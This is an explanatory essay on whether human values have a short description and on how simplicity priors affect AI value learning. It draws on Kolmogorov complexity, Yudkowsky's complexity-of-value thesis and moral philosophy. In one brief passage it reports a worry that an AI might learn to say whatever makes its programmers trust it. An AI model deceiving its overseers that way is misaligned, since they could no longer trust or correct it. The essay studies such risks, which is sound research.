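# Simplicity Priors and the Complexity of Human Values in Value Learning

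## What complexity, simplicity priors and value learning mean

Value learning means building a system that infers what people value from data such as their behaviour, choices or statements, instead of having programmers write those values by hand. It is part of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The usual motive is that hand-written goals tend to be wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) calls manual design "prone to misspecification". But a system that learns values has to start with some expectation about how simple those values are. Moral philosophers have looked for a short theory of value for more than two thousand years and still disagree, and some writers take this as evidence that no short theory fits.

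Suppose a shopping assistant has a record of forty choices by one customer, Ana, who always took the cheaper of two brands of rice, soap or batteries. She may want to spend as little as possible, or she may want to do so unless an animal suffered for the product, an issue that never came up in those choices. Both accounts fit the record perfectly, but they imply different choices when the cheaper box of eggs comes from caged hens. The assistant has to choose a box, so it has to favour one account without any help from the record.

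Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many articles on AI alignment, calls such cases "inductive ambiguities". It gives the example of a program that learns from pictures of tanks but may learn to recognise the lighting instead. One remedy is to ask the user which category they meant. The assistant could ask Ana about eggs. But it can't ask about everything, because there are endless ways to extend forty choices to new ones, so it still needs some rule for which accounts to take seriously at the start.

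Researchers often represent what someone wants as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to the situations or actions the person wants more. *Value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, traces value learning to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. He proposed giving an agent a set of possible utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes, similar to reward functions) and a probability distribution over them. The agent updates this distribution as it gets data, but someone still has to choose the initial distribution, called the prior.

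"Value learning" has narrower and broader meanings. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term only for learning, from human examples, how well decisions accord with values. It has separate names for finding which values matter to a society, estimating each member's priorities and combining them. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from the alignment community, aims to learn a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a capable system could do better for people than they could do for themselves. A system that only imitated Ana would at best shop as well as she does. The ambitious version has to extend her values to choices she has never made, and the prior matters most for those choices.

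### Description length

Calling one account of Ana's wants simpler than another requires a measure of simplicity. The standard formal one is description length: the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces an object. It also goes by the name Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, though Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, write it as

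K_A(x) = min{ |p| : A(p) = x }

where A is the programming language, p a program, |p| its length in bits and x the object it outputs. The object can be a number, a novel or the code for a reward function. A string that repeats "01" a million times has a short description, since the program needs only the pattern, an instruction to repeat it and about 20 bits for the number one million. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

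The length of an object's shortest description depends on the language, but only up to a constant, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove. For example, suppose the shortest LISP program for an object is n bits long, and a Python program of c bits can run any LISP program. Joining them gives a Python program of about n + c bits for the same object. So the shortest Python description exceeds the shortest LISP one by at most about c bits, whatever the object is. A Python interpreter written in LISP gives a similar bound in the other direction. In 1965, Kolmogorov expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, which is negligible compared with the length of *War and Peace*.

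Moral principles are much shorter than *War and Peace*. "Always do what produces the most pleasure" has 41 characters, or 328 bits at eight bits a character, which is about the size of the discrepancy between languages that Kolmogorov was willing to ignore. The sentence is also meaningful only to a reader who already knows what pleasure is. In a language without a word for pleasure, the principle might first need a very long definition in terms of brains or behaviour.

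Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the trouble lies in the order in which languages and sequences are fixed. If two languages are fixed first, the difference per symbol between the complexities they assign shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but if one sequence is fixed first, languages can be chosen to make the difference arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" in that setting, because any sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

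*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows how this affects predictions about what follows ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the simpler prediction is another zero. In a language with perverse enough basic operations, the second program is shorter, and the "simple" prediction is a one. In Ana's case, the length of the exception about animals also depends on the language. It takes a handful of bits if the language has a ready-made instruction for checking whether an animal suffered, but may take thousands if it doesn't.

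### The simplicity prior and Bayes' rule

A simplicity prior is a starting probability distribution that gives less weight to hypotheses with longer descriptions. In the basic version the weight of a hypothesis H is proportional to 2^(-K(H)), where K(H) is its description length, so each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival starts 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely. One that is 100 bits longer starts about 10^30 times less likely. (Solomonoff's own version adds up 2^(-length) over all the minimal programs that produce the data, so a pattern also gains weight if many programs generate it.)

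Bayes' rule combines this with the evidence D:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × 2^(-K(H))

P(D | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. Say the exception about animals adds 10 bits. Both accounts give the first forty choices the same probability, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 for plain thrift, and the assistant buys the caged eggs. Ana sends them back and picks the free-range box. People make mistakes, so suppose such a choice has a probability of 1 in 10 under plain thrift and 9 in 10 under the account with the exception. Each such choice multiplies the odds for the exception by nine. After three of them, the odds still slightly favor plain thrift, at 1,024 to 729. After four, they favor the account with the exception by more than six to one.

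Poor starting weights can add only a limited amount to the total loss of a predictor that averages over a set of hypotheses. Sterkenburg derives this limit for the case where the loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. However long the data run, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis H in the set by at most −log w(H), where w(H) is the starting weight of H. With w(H) = 2^(-K(H)) and logarithms to base 2, the limit is K(H) bits. It is therefore low when the best account of people's values is short and high when it is long, so choosing this prior amounts to betting that the best account is short.

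The choice of language directly affects the odds. If a change of language shifts the gap between two accounts by 200 bits, the odds change by a factor of more than 10^60, and Ana would have to pick the free-range eggs 64 times to offset that. Defenders of the prior reply that different versions of it converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this but points out that no program can compute these priors exactly, so any real learner has to use a computable approximation, and the approximations don't always converge. He concludes that the two standard defences, convergence and approximation, are in tension.

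### Why prefer simple hypotheses at all

Scientists also prefer simpler theories, and their reasons might help defend the prior. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2011) even calls science the application of Ockham's razor, arguing that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about why they should have that chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes Richard Swinburne, who treats it as a basic principle, knowable without evidence, that simplicity is a sign of truth. This is hardly a defence, since it asserts the principle without supporting it. Others appeal to the track record of science, which is mixed. In the 1950s Croizat explained the distribution of plants and animals partly by continental drift, whereas Darwin and Wallace had used only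 migration and natural selection. The older theory needed fewer kinds of thing, but Croizat was right that continents move. Statisticians have a more exact reason to prefer simplicity, since a very flexible theory will fit the errors in its data along with the pattern (overfitting), though they disagree about how heavily to penalise complexity.

The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that a preference for simplicity has any general justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the preference always rests on background assumptions about the subject, and that what supports it in one field may have nothing to do with what supports it in another. If he is right, we would need reasons that have to do with people to expect a short account of what Ana wants, and the success of short laws in mechanics is not such a reason.

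Solomonoff's method comes with a proof that its predictions converge on the truth for every pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg argues that the proof doesn't clearly justify favoring simplicity, because it requires only that the prior give every such pattern some weight, and a prior with quite different weights could do that. He still thinks a learner needs some bias. Every method that a computer can actually run has restrictive assumptions built in, and he advises finding out what they are and what kind of data they suit.

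### Four things that could be complex

"Human values are complex" can be a claim about at least four different things, and it may be true of some but not others.

It can be about the true moral principles, if there are any. The main ethical theories are rival accounts of these principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) gives a one-line criterion for each. For consequentialists, the right action is the available one that produces the most good. Deontologists judge an action by duties, or by respect for persons, even where a violation would produce more good. For virtue ethicists, the right action is the one a virtuous person would characteristically perform. Ethicists also divide into monists, who think there is one basic value or principle, and pluralists, who think there are several, none of which reduces to another. Jeremy Bentham was a consequentialist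 with a single value, pleasure, while G. E. Moore was a consequentialist with several. Among deontologists, Immanuel Kant worked from one supreme principle and W. D. Ross from a number of duties that can conflict.

A simplicity prior doesn't automatically favour monism over pluralism. The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave straight-line laws a higher prior probability than parabolic ones because they are simpler. Karl Popper objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that every straight line is a parabola with one coefficient at zero, so the family of parabolas can't be less probable than the family of straight lines. Likewise, monism is pluralism with all the weights but one at zero. One can define pluralism to exclude these cases, but there may still be enough pluralist theories to make up for their lower individual probabilities. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior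 probability, 1,024 pluralist theories that are each 10 bits longer than a single monist theory are together as probable as that theory.

The claim can also be about what a person wants, whether or not it is good. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this in two parts: functions that score how well an option fits each value, and an ordering of the options derived from those scores. The two parts can differ greatly in length. Ana's rule for trading fairness against comfort might contain two numbers, while a program that recognises fairness might take up gigabytes.

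People also make judgements about particular cases. Many think a driver may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. Moral theorists treat such judgements as their data, and many agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "common-sense is a bit of a mess". The judgements could be messy even if the true principle is short, because people might apply it badly. Conversely, people might judge by a crude rule of thumb that misses most of what matters.

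Finally, the claim can be about a procedure for finding values. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff define a conditional version of description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Given records of human life, a short program might output a very long account of what people value, because most of the information would come from the records. This is compatible with the complexity-of-value thesis, which is that no short, direct statement of goals would lead a powerful system to outcomes people would find good. Arbital's *Complexity of value* does not rule out short "meta" solutions, such as a system that learns values from labelled data.

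The same article also considers a machine with perhaps 100 states that reruns evolutionary histories until it finds a species like ours, then reads off its values. Such a machine would be a short program for human values, so by the strict definition they would be simple. Arbital sets this case aside because the computation is unrealistic and would create and discard a hundred billion sapient races.

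Moral philosophers argue mostly about principles and test them against judgements about cases, whereas a value learner assigns prior probabilities to accounts of what people want. Philosophers have not agreed on a principle in two thousand years, which might mean that the true principle is long or only that people's judgements are messy. Neither explanation would by itself determine how likely one account of what Ana wants is relative to another.

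## The case that human values have no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did most to develop the complexity-of-value thesis. He presents it as a step beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, such as maximizing paperclips. Good goals could still be easy to write down if orthogonality is true. In the Arbital article on complexity of value, Yudkowsky writes that building a benevolent AI might not be especially hard if a program that aimed at good outcomes were barely longer than one that aimed at making diamonds. He thinks it would have to be far longer, and he divides the complexity-of-value thesis into intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

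Human values are intrinsically complex if what people want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a person living in a simulation. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good. It has to keep asking because no answer follows from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still convey the right intuition. He thinks writing the full definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats.

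Incompressibility means that the facts about what people value can't be reduced to an elegant principle, and that no simple instruction produces good outcomes. The first claim adds little, since facts that no simple rule generates can't be reduced to one. The second adds more, since a short instruction might produce good outcomes without describing what people value, just as "Keep the room at 20 degrees" can keep a family comfortable without describing comfort.

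Fragility means that small errors in the description destroy most of the value. Yudkowsky supposes that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, perhaps because the missing bytes specified that someone conscious must be there to enjoy it. In an earlier wording on Arbital, the result could even be negative. Fragility doesn't follow from length. A four-digit door code is useless with one digit wrong, while a photograph of millions of bytes remains recognisable after losing a twentieth of its pixels.

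The thesis needs values to be fragile as well as complex, because Yudkowsky wants to rule out simple goals that would secure even 20% of the possible value. If values had a long description but were robust, a short approximation might do well. *Rationality Reading Group* summarizes his essay *Value is Fragile* as saying that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defends a related view, that the best futures are a narrow target, but concedes that this isn't intuitively obvious. The view implies that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that would seem wonderful to us.

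### Indirect solutions and the comparison with facts

The thesis applies only to goals that a programmer states directly, so it does not rule out "meta" solutions such as value learning, whose programs could be short. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is another such solution. The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

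But according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule that turns observations of people into their true values. Yudkowsky also warns that examples may not settle every detail. If they leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes (400 bits) open, 2^400 (more than 10^120) accounts fit the examples equally well, and the choice among them depends entirely on the prior.

One commenter on the article doubts that the exact degree of complexity makes much difference to policy. The commenter thinks we aren't confident enough in any specification of what we want to commit to it irrevocably, and wouldn't be even if every human were certain of wanting only diamond. The reply is that complexity also affects modest jobs, since it may be hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without covering galaxies with pink cars.

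Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which may have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and those that match the evidence. Natural selection gave people abilities for finding fruit and avoiding poisonous snakes, and they later used the same abilities to work out how planets move. He expects an AI trained on varied factual problems to generalise in the same way. But he thinks an AI trained on a few kinds of moral problem may fail at the next kind. If it did seem to produce correct moral answers it hadn't been trained to give, he would suspect it had learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it.

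This comparison is uneven because preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence is a method for finding facts, whereas a list of what people value is a set of findings. Many sets of factual findings are long too, and some, such as the street map of Paris, can't be produced by a very short program. The method should be compared with a method for finding values, which the thesis does not rule out. The two methods would still differ, because a bridge collapse can expose a wrong belief about steel, but it's less clear what would expose a wrong value.

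The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether we should want an account of values to be simple. We prefer simple models of facts because we think they are better guides to the truth. If there is no moral truth independent of our attitudes, he argues, we have no such reason to simplify our values. This removes one reason to expect human values to have a short description, without showing that they need a long one. The argument also has less force for a value learner than for someone deciding what to value, because the learner is trying to predict facts, such as which eggs Ana will send back.

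### Frankena's list

To make the thesis intuitive, Yudkowsky uses the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list has eighteen entries, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, power, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) also cites Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (second edition, 1973).

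One objection is that some entries are only means to others. For example, people might want freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky replies that an agent with few options that cared only about happiness might give people a bit more freedom. A very powerful one would find a better way to increase happiness, such as making a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If that outcome strikes us as bad, we must want freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

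This is a good argument against reducing everything to happiness, at least for people who share the reaction, which a convinced hedonist doesn't. But it tests only whether one item on the list is a means to another, and a list can have a short generator even when none of its items are. For example, a program of a few lines can print the first million prime numbers, though they fill a thick book and someone who had seen only the book might think they had no pattern.

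The list also combines what people in many cultures value. Ana may care about half of it. If a learner serves only Ana, it needs a description of only her values, which could be much shorter than a description of everyone's.

Most of the length of a full description would probably come from defining the entries, not from their number. In English the list is about 600 characters, or 4,900 bits, some fifteen times as long as the hedonist's one-sentence principle. A program that could recognise friendship or a just distribution would probably be far longer than either. Yudkowsky relies on this too, since he doubts that many of the terms have simple definitions. But "pleasure" may also need a long definition, so monists about value can accept much of what he says.

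### The counting argument

Yudkowsky has a more general reason to expect attempts at reduction to fail, which is that most strings can't be compressed. Take all the strings of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2^8000 of them. If a string compresses to 990 bytes, some program of at most 7,920 bits prints it. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so the fraction of strings that compress this far is less than

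2^7921 / 2^8000 = 2^(−79)

or about 1 in 6 × 10^23. The article gives "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is true but far too weak. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the figure is about right for a saving of 10 bits, not 10 bytes. For compression all the way down to 10 bytes, the fraction is below 2^(−7919).

The arithmetic applies to values only if values resemble a string picked at random, with every string equally likely. Hardly anything people study is like that. Nearly all strings of 1,000 bytes are gibberish, but nearly all the letters and recipes on someone's computer are meaningful text that ordinary software compresses well. The first 8,000 binary digits of pi look random, yet a short program prints them. To apply the argument to values, we'd first need to know that the process that produced them was rather like coin tossing. That is close to assuming the intrinsic complexity that the argument was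 supposed to support.

The 1,000 bytes are also an assumption, and Yudkowsky clearly means the number as an illustration. He says Frankena's list would not fit into one page of Python code, but 1,000 bytes is only about twenty lines.

The counting argument can't refute a simplicity prior either, because it assumes a different prior, in which all strings of a given length are equally probable. A simplicity prior makes a particular string with a 100-byte description 2^7200 times as probable as one with no description shorter than 1,000 bytes. Someone who accepts the simplicity prior has already rejected equal probabilities, and counting strings gives them no reason to reconsider. Evidence about people could change their mind. Yudkowsky himself says there is no central demonstration that every proposed reduction must fail. He warns against such reductions with two examples, Jeremy Bentham's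 reduction of value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to better compression of what we sense.

One variant of the argument is that a brain holds so much accidental detail that it would be surprising if it all amounted to a simple goal. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about the thesis on LessWrong, replied that much of the detail may be irrelevant to what a person wants. For example, some people with Tourette syndrome swear involuntarily, and a full description of their behaviour has to include the swearing, but a description of their values doesn't. This variant is incomplete without a reason to think that a large share of the detail belongs to values.

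### Evolution and the size of the genome

The evolutionary argument tries to explain why human values would have no short description. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is a short criterion. But it gave people separate desires, for sweet food, sex, company, status and so on, rather than only a desire for descendants. Each of these desires helped their ancestors reproduce in the conditions of the time, but people can now satisfy them without reproducing, as when they use contraception. So the short criterion that shaped our desires doesn't describe them. To derive them from it, a program would also need a great deal of information about ancestral environments and accidents.

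The human genome puts a rough upper limit on how much information people inherit. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Whatever is innate in human values can therefore be described in roughly that much space or less, given the cellular machinery that reads the genome.

The size of the genome is weak evidence of how complex human values are, mainly because it sets only an upper limit, which is compatible with innate values that take a few hundred bits to describe. The limit is 775,000 times the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's example, and most of what the genome specifies has nothing to do with values. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person and, as far as anyone knows, no values. The limit also leaves out whatever people learn from parents, books and neighbours.

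The evolutionary argument makes it likely that people have many desires that don't reduce to one another, but it is weaker evidence about which of them would survive reflection. Moral philosophers often test values by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they cohere. Wei Dai suggested that many apparent values are mere habits of behaviour that people would discard in the process. He wasn't sure he would keep boredom, for instance, since he often wished he got bored less easily. Others doubted that reflection would simplify values much, because having some desires makes people want to keep them. Parents who love their children don't usually want to stop loving them, however long they think about it.

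### Complex values can have simple best outcomes

Even if people's values are complex, the outcome that satisfies them best may be simple. Wei Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human being, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he gives his values to an extremely powerful AI, the universe becomes very uniform, even though his values are slightly more complex than ours.

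Description length helps explain why. A program can go through a finite set of possible outcomes and print the one that scores highest, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(values) + K(set of outcomes) + c

where c is a constant for the searching part of the program. Simple values therefore give a simple best outcome, in this technical sense, as long as the set of outcomes is itself simple to describe. But the formula sets only an upper limit, and complex values can have a simple best outcome too.

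Wei Dai thinks something like this might be true of people. Most of our desires may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, and only a few may keep growing with the resources available. Suppose total value is a sum to which seventeen of Frankena's eighteen values can each contribute at most 100 units, while the last can contribute a million. An AI that pursued only the last value would lose at most 1,700 units, or less than 0.2% of the maximum. If human values are like this, we could perhaps write down the few that matter by hand.

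He points out that this depends on adding the values together. If they multiply, so that pleasure is worth nothing without someone real to share it with, leaving one out can reduce the total to zero. The fragility claim in effect assumes something like multiplication. The alien also illustrates a problem for value learning, because a record of his everyday choices would show almost no sign of the value that would matter most once he had the power to act on it.

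### The argument from history

In a March 2016 discussion under *Rationality Reading Group*, a commenter cited philosophers' record as additional evidence, which the arguments above do not rely on. The commenter argued that a really simple model of human values is unlikely to be accurate because millions of years of arbitrary events formed them, and even less likely if "lots of clever people have looked for simple answers" without finding a good one. Another participant objected that expecting complexity is a poor guide to finding a solution, since there are vastly many complex theories and they have little in common. This participant thought it better to aim for simplicity and justify each step away from it. The commenter granted most of this but thought the expectation still useful for people tempted by overly simple theories.

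Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, develop the historical argument at more length. They start from the theory of knowledge, where every new definition of knowledge since 1963 has met new counterexamples, and argue that ethics is stuck on a similar "merry-go-round". A utilitarianism that values only pleasure implies that we should plug ourselves into a machine that stimulates it. A theory of strict duties may forbid someone to stop and save a car crash victim if stopping would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch. More sophisticated theories meet counterexamples of their own. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Beavers, who observed in 2012 that after more than two millennia there is still no consensus on how to tell right from wrong.

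Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie with enormous power that will enforce any set of moral principles literally throughout the universe. If told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Some of these failures are due to wording, since a defender of desire satisfaction could say she meant the desires people have now. Others are due to real disagreement about what is good. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every theory would fail, and they name thirteen they don't examine, from rule utilitarianism to W. D. Ross's theory of duties.

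Muehlhauser and Helm turn to psychology for stronger evidence. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the other photograph before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the switch, and some who had chosen a solemn face said they liked the woman's smile. This suggests that people don't know their own preferences well, but it doesn't show that the preferences are complex, because people can be ignorant of simple things too. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves think that people's values might become simpler after reflection, since someone free to choose her own desires might not keep a craving for ice cream, for example.

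Rob Bensinger, who has also worked at MIRI, proposes that ethicists accept as a basic finding that human values are a messy product of evolution and that no short set of rules captures them, though some sets are better idealisations than others. He wants them to stop asking which simple theory is true and instead piece together psychological models of human morality.

A critic in the same discussion replied that mainstream ethicists never assumed values were simple, that psychologists already study human morality, and that a purely descriptive project gives up on improving it. One answer was that philosophers could still ask what people would value if they were wiser and knew more. But if the critic is right about the mainstream, philosophers may not have spent long looking for a short theory, so there may be no failed search to learn from. They may even have had reasons to avoid such a theory.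 A contributor to Justice Everywhere, a blog by political theorists, made this point when replying to a comment on their own deliberately provocative post. They took the title of Frances Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics* as a sign that philosophers need ethics to be intricate, because they would be out of a job if it were simple.

Written out in full, the argument from history runs as follows:

1. For more than two thousand years, many able people have searched for a short theory of value.
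2. If a short theory fitted people's moral judgements, they would probably have found it and come to agree on it.
3. They have not agreed on one, and every short theory so far conflicts with judgements that most people won't give up.
4. So probably no short theory fits people's moral judgements (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If no short theory fits people's moral judgements, the values that a learner has to infer have no short description either.
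6. So those values probably have no short description (from 4 and 5).
7. A value learner should not strongly favour short descriptions of something that probably has none.
8. So a value learner should not use a prior that strongly favours short accounts of people's values (from 6 and 7).

Bensinger's critic denies premise 1, and the thirteen theories that Muehlhauser and Helm set aside leave room for doubt about premise 3. Premise 5 moves from judgements about right and wrong to everything a person wants, including which soap Ana buys. Premise 7 can only be about how fast the weights shrink as accounts get longer. If a learner considers infinitely many accounts, the weights of ever longer ones must eventually shrink towards zero under any prior, because all the weights have to add up to one.

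## What moral philosophers have agreed and disagreed about

The argument from history depends on two claims: able philosophers have long searched for a short theory of value, and every short theory so far conflicts with judgements most people won't give up. The search is easiest to follow from the late eighteenth century, when Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham each tried to base all of morality on one principle.

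### One principle: Bentham, Kant and Sidgwick

In 1789, Bentham proposed judging actions by how much they increase the happiness of everyone they affect. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, so the 41-character sentence "Always do what produces the most pleasure" is a fair summary. To measure pleasure, he listed seven things to consider: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how near it is, whether it leads to further pleasures, whether pain follows, and how many people it reaches. But he didn't say how to weigh these against each other, so his list can't be used to decide whether a minute of ecstasy is worth more than a pleasant afternoon.

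Kant's principle of 1785 is roughly "Act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow", which has 62 characters. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't will that everyone follow his principle. But the result depends on how he describes his act. If his principle is that people called Hans who owe exactly forty thalers may lie about it on Tuesdays, everyone could follow it and people would still believe promises. Kant's principle therefore needs a further rule for which descriptions of an act count, and that rule would have to be long enough to exclude descriptions like this one.

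Henry Sidgwick tried to show in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people who rely on self-evident moral rules must end up as utilitarians if they apply their own method rigorously. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sidgwick cared that the argument use only premises such people already accept. He could not find an argument that met this standard and would persuade an egoist, who thinks that each person should pursue their own good. This left him with two short principles, one utilitarian and one egoist, that each seemed rational to him, and no rule for choosing between them. In an example by Brad Hooker, they conflict for a soldier in a front-line trench who has promised his comrades to stay but would be safer if he ran. Sidgwick saw that a God who rewarded duty would remove the conflict, but he didn't think ethics could establish that such a God exists.

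A more recent single principle comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism: "An act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it." That is 75 characters, but applying it depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. In Scanlon's example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and engineers could free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Bentham would add up the viewers' pleasure. Scanlon thinks the engineers must free the man because of a rule that the principle doesn't state, which is that small complaints from different people don't add up to a large one.

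### A list of duties, or no principles at all

In 1930, W. D. Ross rejected the idea of a single moral principle in favour of a list of basic duties, something like "Keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, reward merit, help others, improve yourself, harm no one". These seven duties take 107 characters to write down, only 45 more than Kant's single principle.

Ross's list again leaves out much of the content. "Harm", for instance, needs a baseline. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices may ruin the shop next door, but most people would deny that she has harmed its owner in the sense Ross's duty forbids. They would be less sure whether a passer-by who lets a stranger drown has harmed him. The list also lacks weights. Ross thought that duties can conflict and that no general rules rank them in every case, so a person has to judge which duty is stronger in the case of the promised lunch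 and the car crash. A program that followed Ross would need a substitute for that judgement, and the substitute might be far longer than the list.

Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that morality needs general principles. In his view, a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. For example, the pleasure an act would give is usually a reason to do it, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public hanging seems to be no reason to hold one. A fixed list of duties would therefore give the wrong answer in some cases, however carefully someone weighted the duties.

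Dancy's view is weaker than the claim that morality can't be compressed at all. A person with good moral judgement has a finite brain, so some program of finite length would reproduce her verdicts. Dancy can accept this, and would deny only that the program has to contain anything we would recognise as a moral principle.

### How much "maximise happiness" leaves out

Suppose a town council wants to maximise happiness and has one empty field. It can turn the field into a park, lease it to an egg farm or build houses on it. The town has 1,000 residents, each with 50 units of happiness over their lives. The park would give each of them 2 more. The farm would give each of them 3 more, through cheaper food, but it would bring into existence 5,000 hens with slightly more suffering than pleasure in their lives, at −1 unit each. The houses would reduce each resident's happiness by 1 unit through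 noise and traffic, but families in them would have 200 children who would not otherwise exist, each with 40 units.

| Option | Average for current residents | Total for all people and animals | Average for all people and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 52 | 52,000 | 52 |
| Egg farm | 53 | 48,000 | 8 |
| Houses | 49 | 57,000 | 47.5 |

The council should lease the field to the farm if only current residents count, build houses if it wants the largest total happiness, and make a park if it wants the highest average. "Maximise happiness" doesn't specify which of these measures to use.

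A moral theory also needs a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain. Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, describes a choice among three options. One of the first two will produce 100 units and the other none, but the agent doesn't know which. The third will certainly produce 90. The third is the sensible choice, even though one of the first two would have the best result. Either the sensible option or the one with the best result can count as right, depending on the theory. A theory must also specify whether it applies to single acts or general rules.

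Such choices add little length. Picking one of three columns takes less than 2 bits, and twelve more choices with eight options each would take only 36 bits.

The numbers in the table are much harder to get. To produce them from a physical description of the town, a program would have to find the minds in it, work out how each one feels, and put the feelings of hens and people on one scale. If each hen's life were worth −0.1 units instead of −1, the farm's total would be 52,500 and the farm would rank above the park. The numbers also depend on whether happiness is a feeling. On the view that people are well off when they get what they want, a widow who has moved away could be worse off if the council builds on the field where her husband proposed, even if she never hears of it.

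The council also needs forecasts of noise, food prices and births, but followers of any theory would need these facts about the town, so they shouldn't count towards the length of Bentham's. Ross's theory is missing definitions too. His duty to help others also needs an account of what makes people better off, and his other duties need definitions of promises and merit. Bentham's theory may still be shorter than Ross's when both are complete, but we can't tell by how much from the one-sentence versions.

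### What philosophers believe now

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, provides the best evidence of what philosophers currently think. It collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About 8,000 were invited, according to Daily Nous' *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins* (2020), so more than three-quarters didn't take part. All participants received 40 main questions, and each of the other 60 went to a sixth of participants, who could choose to answer more (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

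Four of the main questions in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* bear directly on the search for a short theory. Two are about whether to switch a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge when that is the only way to save the five. Another is about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life. The figures in brackets leave out people who accepted more than one answer.

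| Question | Accept or lean towards | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?" | virtue ethics 37.0% (25.0%); deontology 32.1% (19.7%); consequentialism 30.6% (21.4%); other 33.8% | 1,741 |
| "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?" | switch 63.4% (62.5%); don't switch 13.3% (12.6%); other 24.9% | 1,736 |
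| What to do if "pushing man off bridge will save five on track below" | don't push 56.0% (55.8%); push 22.0% (21.6%); other 22.6% | 1,740 |
| "Experience machine (would you enter?)" | no 76.9%; yes 13.3%; other 9.8% | 1,642 |

No theory of ethics has a majority, and many philosophers don't choose just one. The three theories' combined share falls by 33 percentage points when respondents who accepted more than one are left out. Each of these respondents was counted two or three times in that share, so they make up between 11% and 17% of all respondents.

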